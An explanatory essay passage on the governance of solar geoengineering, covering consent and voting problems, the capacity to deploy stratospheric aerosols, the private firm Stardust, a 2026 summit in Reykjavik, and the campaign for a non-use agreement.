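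Bostrom and colleagues raise a related difficulty about voting. If only the countries able to deploy can vote, countries that never developed the technology because they thought it a mistake will have no say, and the result will favour deployment. If everyone affected votes, the outcome may depend on people who lack the power to enforce it. They also imagine five capable nations, four of which promise to obey the vote. The fifth wants to vote but will deploy whatever the result. Excluding it seems fair and might encourage others to make the promise, but wouldn't stop it from deploying.

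Compensation can't replace permission. A man who leaves a fair price on the doorstep has still taken his neighbour's car without permission. But compensation promised beforehand can change what people will agree to. Farmers may be more willing to accept solar geoengineering if they are insured against drought before the first aircraft takes off and don't have to prove what caused the drought. Permission is mostly unnecessary for a fix that people can opt out of, such as cultivated meat, but solar geoengineering needs it because nobody can opt out.

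A cooling programme is easier to reverse while it is small. If countries stopped a programme that had cooled the planet by 0.1°C, they could cope with the warming that returned, but 1°C would be harder to cope with. So a small start is easier to justify than the large programme it might grow into. A permit could expire after five years unless countries renewed it, and could include a schedule for winding the programme down. But there is reason to doubt that countries would ever use the schedule. Gardiner argues that big projects tend to get finished once begun, because people want to justify what they have spent and because institutions grow up to promote them.

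### Who could act, and who is preparing to

Major economies could afford large-scale aerosol injection, and possibly the largest companies and richest individuals could too. According to Horton, Smith and Keith (2025) in *Who Could Deploy Stratospheric Aerosol Injection?*, money isn't the main obstacle. A programme to cool the planet by 1°C by mid-century would need a hundred or more special high-altitude aircraft, which nobody has built. They concluded that only ten countries could develop them: the United States, China, Russia, India, Japan, Brazil, Canada, France, Germany and the United Kingdom. Only the United States and China are powerful enough to go ahead against strong opposition.

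If they are right, most desperate countries couldn't act alone, and the curse is less severe for this kind of programme. With two independent actors and a 5 per cent chance of error each, the risk is about 10 per cent instead of 40. But the climate would then depend largely on the two biggest emitters, which have the weakest case for claiming an emergency. The three researchers chose so rapid a programme as an extreme case and don't think it would be sensible. Smaller programmes would be open to more actors. *Highly decentralized solar geoengineering*, by Reynolds and Wagner, explores whether environmental groups and other private actors might carry out solar geoengineering with many small balloons. All these researchers have made careers in the subject. Harvard describes Horton and his co-authors as members of its solar geoengineering programme, though they had no specific funding for the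 paper.

The best-funded private developer is Stardust Solutions, an Israeli-American company founded in 2023. It has raised $75 million and hopes to make billions, according to Hiar's *A closely guarded plan to cool Earth is revealed* (2026). In May 2026 it ended much of its secrecy by describing its particles, which contain amorphous silica, a material found in many consumer products. WAMC's *A solar geoengineering company* (2026) reports that they also contain calcium carbonate, as eggshells do, and that the company has applied for a patent. Stardust wants government contracts to make, spread and monitor the particles, according to E&E News' *Global cooling startup raises $60M to test sun-reflecting technology*.

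Stardust's chief executive, Yanai Yedvab, has said that the company won't deploy anything until governments authorise it (Meyer, 2025, *Stardust Solutions, a Geoengineering Startup, Raises $60 Million*). That is a real commitment, but the governments giving permission would also be the customers. A contract with one of them would satisfy the company's promise but not the Tollgate Principles. DW reports that Stardust has worked with a law firm to lobby the US government, which Yedvab describes as informing policymakers about its work and the need for oversight.

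The company does better on disclosure than it used to. Irvine's *Stardust Publishes New Details on Its Climate Cooling Plans* (2026) reports that it has written six studies for peer review and that Yedvab has promised to open the work to independent validation. In April it also published 14 pages of safety guidelines for the whole field (Hiar, *Solar geoengineering startup sets its own rules*, 2026). It is less clear what the company has done outdoors. It planned contained tests for as early as that month. SRM360's *Stardust* says the company appears to have carried out some form of outdoor experiment, but the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer* says it is unclear whether any has taken place. Outsiders can't consent to a test if they can't tell whether a company has run it.

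Waxman, Yahav and colleagues (2026) argued in *Decision-Making on Sunlight Reflection Technology Needs Measurement*, published on the legal website Lawfare on 3 December, that engineered particles can help build the measuring tools any decision would need. Amyad Spector, one of the four authors, co-founded Stardust, whose business is engineered particles. Better measurement would be useful even to opponents of the technology, but such a measurement programme could also give Stardust its first customers before anyone had decided whether to use it.

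In October more than 250 people from six continents met in Reykjavik for the Global Risk and Stabilization Summit. Heatmap News' *Geoengineering's Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) reports that a programme of the non-profit Renaissance Philanthropy organised it. The stated aims, quoted in SRM360's *The Global Risk and Stabilization Summit 2026*, included expanding the field's money and workforce "by orders of magnitude" by 2035. The organisers also fund some of the research, including through a $6.5 million Arctic programme. Renaissance Philanthropy's *A bold research initiative to stabilize the Arctic* says that governments and communities have not agreed on who should act there, how, or on what authority.

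DSG's *Big ambitions, bigger questions* gives a participant's view of the summit. DSG works on the governance of solar geoengineering and co-hosted a session with the Arctic programme and the American Geophysical Union (AGU), so it isn't a neutral observer. It welcomed the wider interest but found that people from the Global South and from climate-vulnerable communities made up a small share of those present. A few days earlier, participants at a larger assembly on the Arctic had asked what real consent would look like and how communities could influence research before plans were under way. DSG heard less about this at the summit. The AGU (2026) is helping to develop shared tools for showing how researchers make decisions and manage risks, but using them is voluntary.

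The campaign for a Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement wants governments to stop this work now because, it argues, existing institutions can't govern planetary deployment fairly or effectively. It demands an end to public funding for developing the technology, a ban on outdoor experiments and a refusal to grant patents, among other measures. Stardust shows a difficulty with adopting only some of these. If governments stopped funding research but still granted patents, private investors would own a larger share of the knowledge. The campaigners can answer that they want all the measures together, and that commercial interest was predictable. When Stardust announced a $60 million funding round, Bruggink, Low and colleagues asked in *Solar geoengineering for profit* why advocates of geoengineering were surprised.

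Wewerinke-Singh and other legal, social and natural scientists published a legal argument for the non-use campaign's position in *Earth System Governance* in November 2026. According to the University of Amsterdam, they start from the rule that precaution ordinarily restrains an activity until evidence shows that its risks are acceptable. They argue that only full-scale deployment could show how aerosols would affect the climate and ecosystems, and that this would impose the risks it was meant to assess. They conclude that states should commit not to develop, test outdoors or use the technology, while leaving general climate research free. They reject a UN Environment Programme working paper from May, which found solar geoengineering not viable at present but called continued research under global oversight prudent. In their view, letting people take part in governing research can't replace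 the power to decide. Wewerinke-Singh and her co-author Aarti Gupta also contributed to the campaign's response to Stardust, so they approached the legal question with a position already.

The lawyers' argument is strong against anyone who would treat a few small experiments as proof that deployment is safe. It is less convincing as a reason to stop all development, because studying a design can also reveal that it is worse than people thought. Precaution applies to warming too. The lawyers answer that cutting emissions reduces that danger without adding another, which is true as long as countries make the cuts, but the hot country in 2045 is in trouble because they didn't.

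Governments have not yet gone as far as the campaign wants. *Monthly Solar Geoengineering Updates (April'2026)* (2026) reported that the Council of the European Union had called for a moratorium on deployment but not on research. Many US state legislatures have considered bills to prohibit or strictly regulate outdoor research and deployment, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. These measures bind only the places that adopt them. Careful countries that give up the research while others continue will have less expertise to challenge a rival's claim that its particles are safe.
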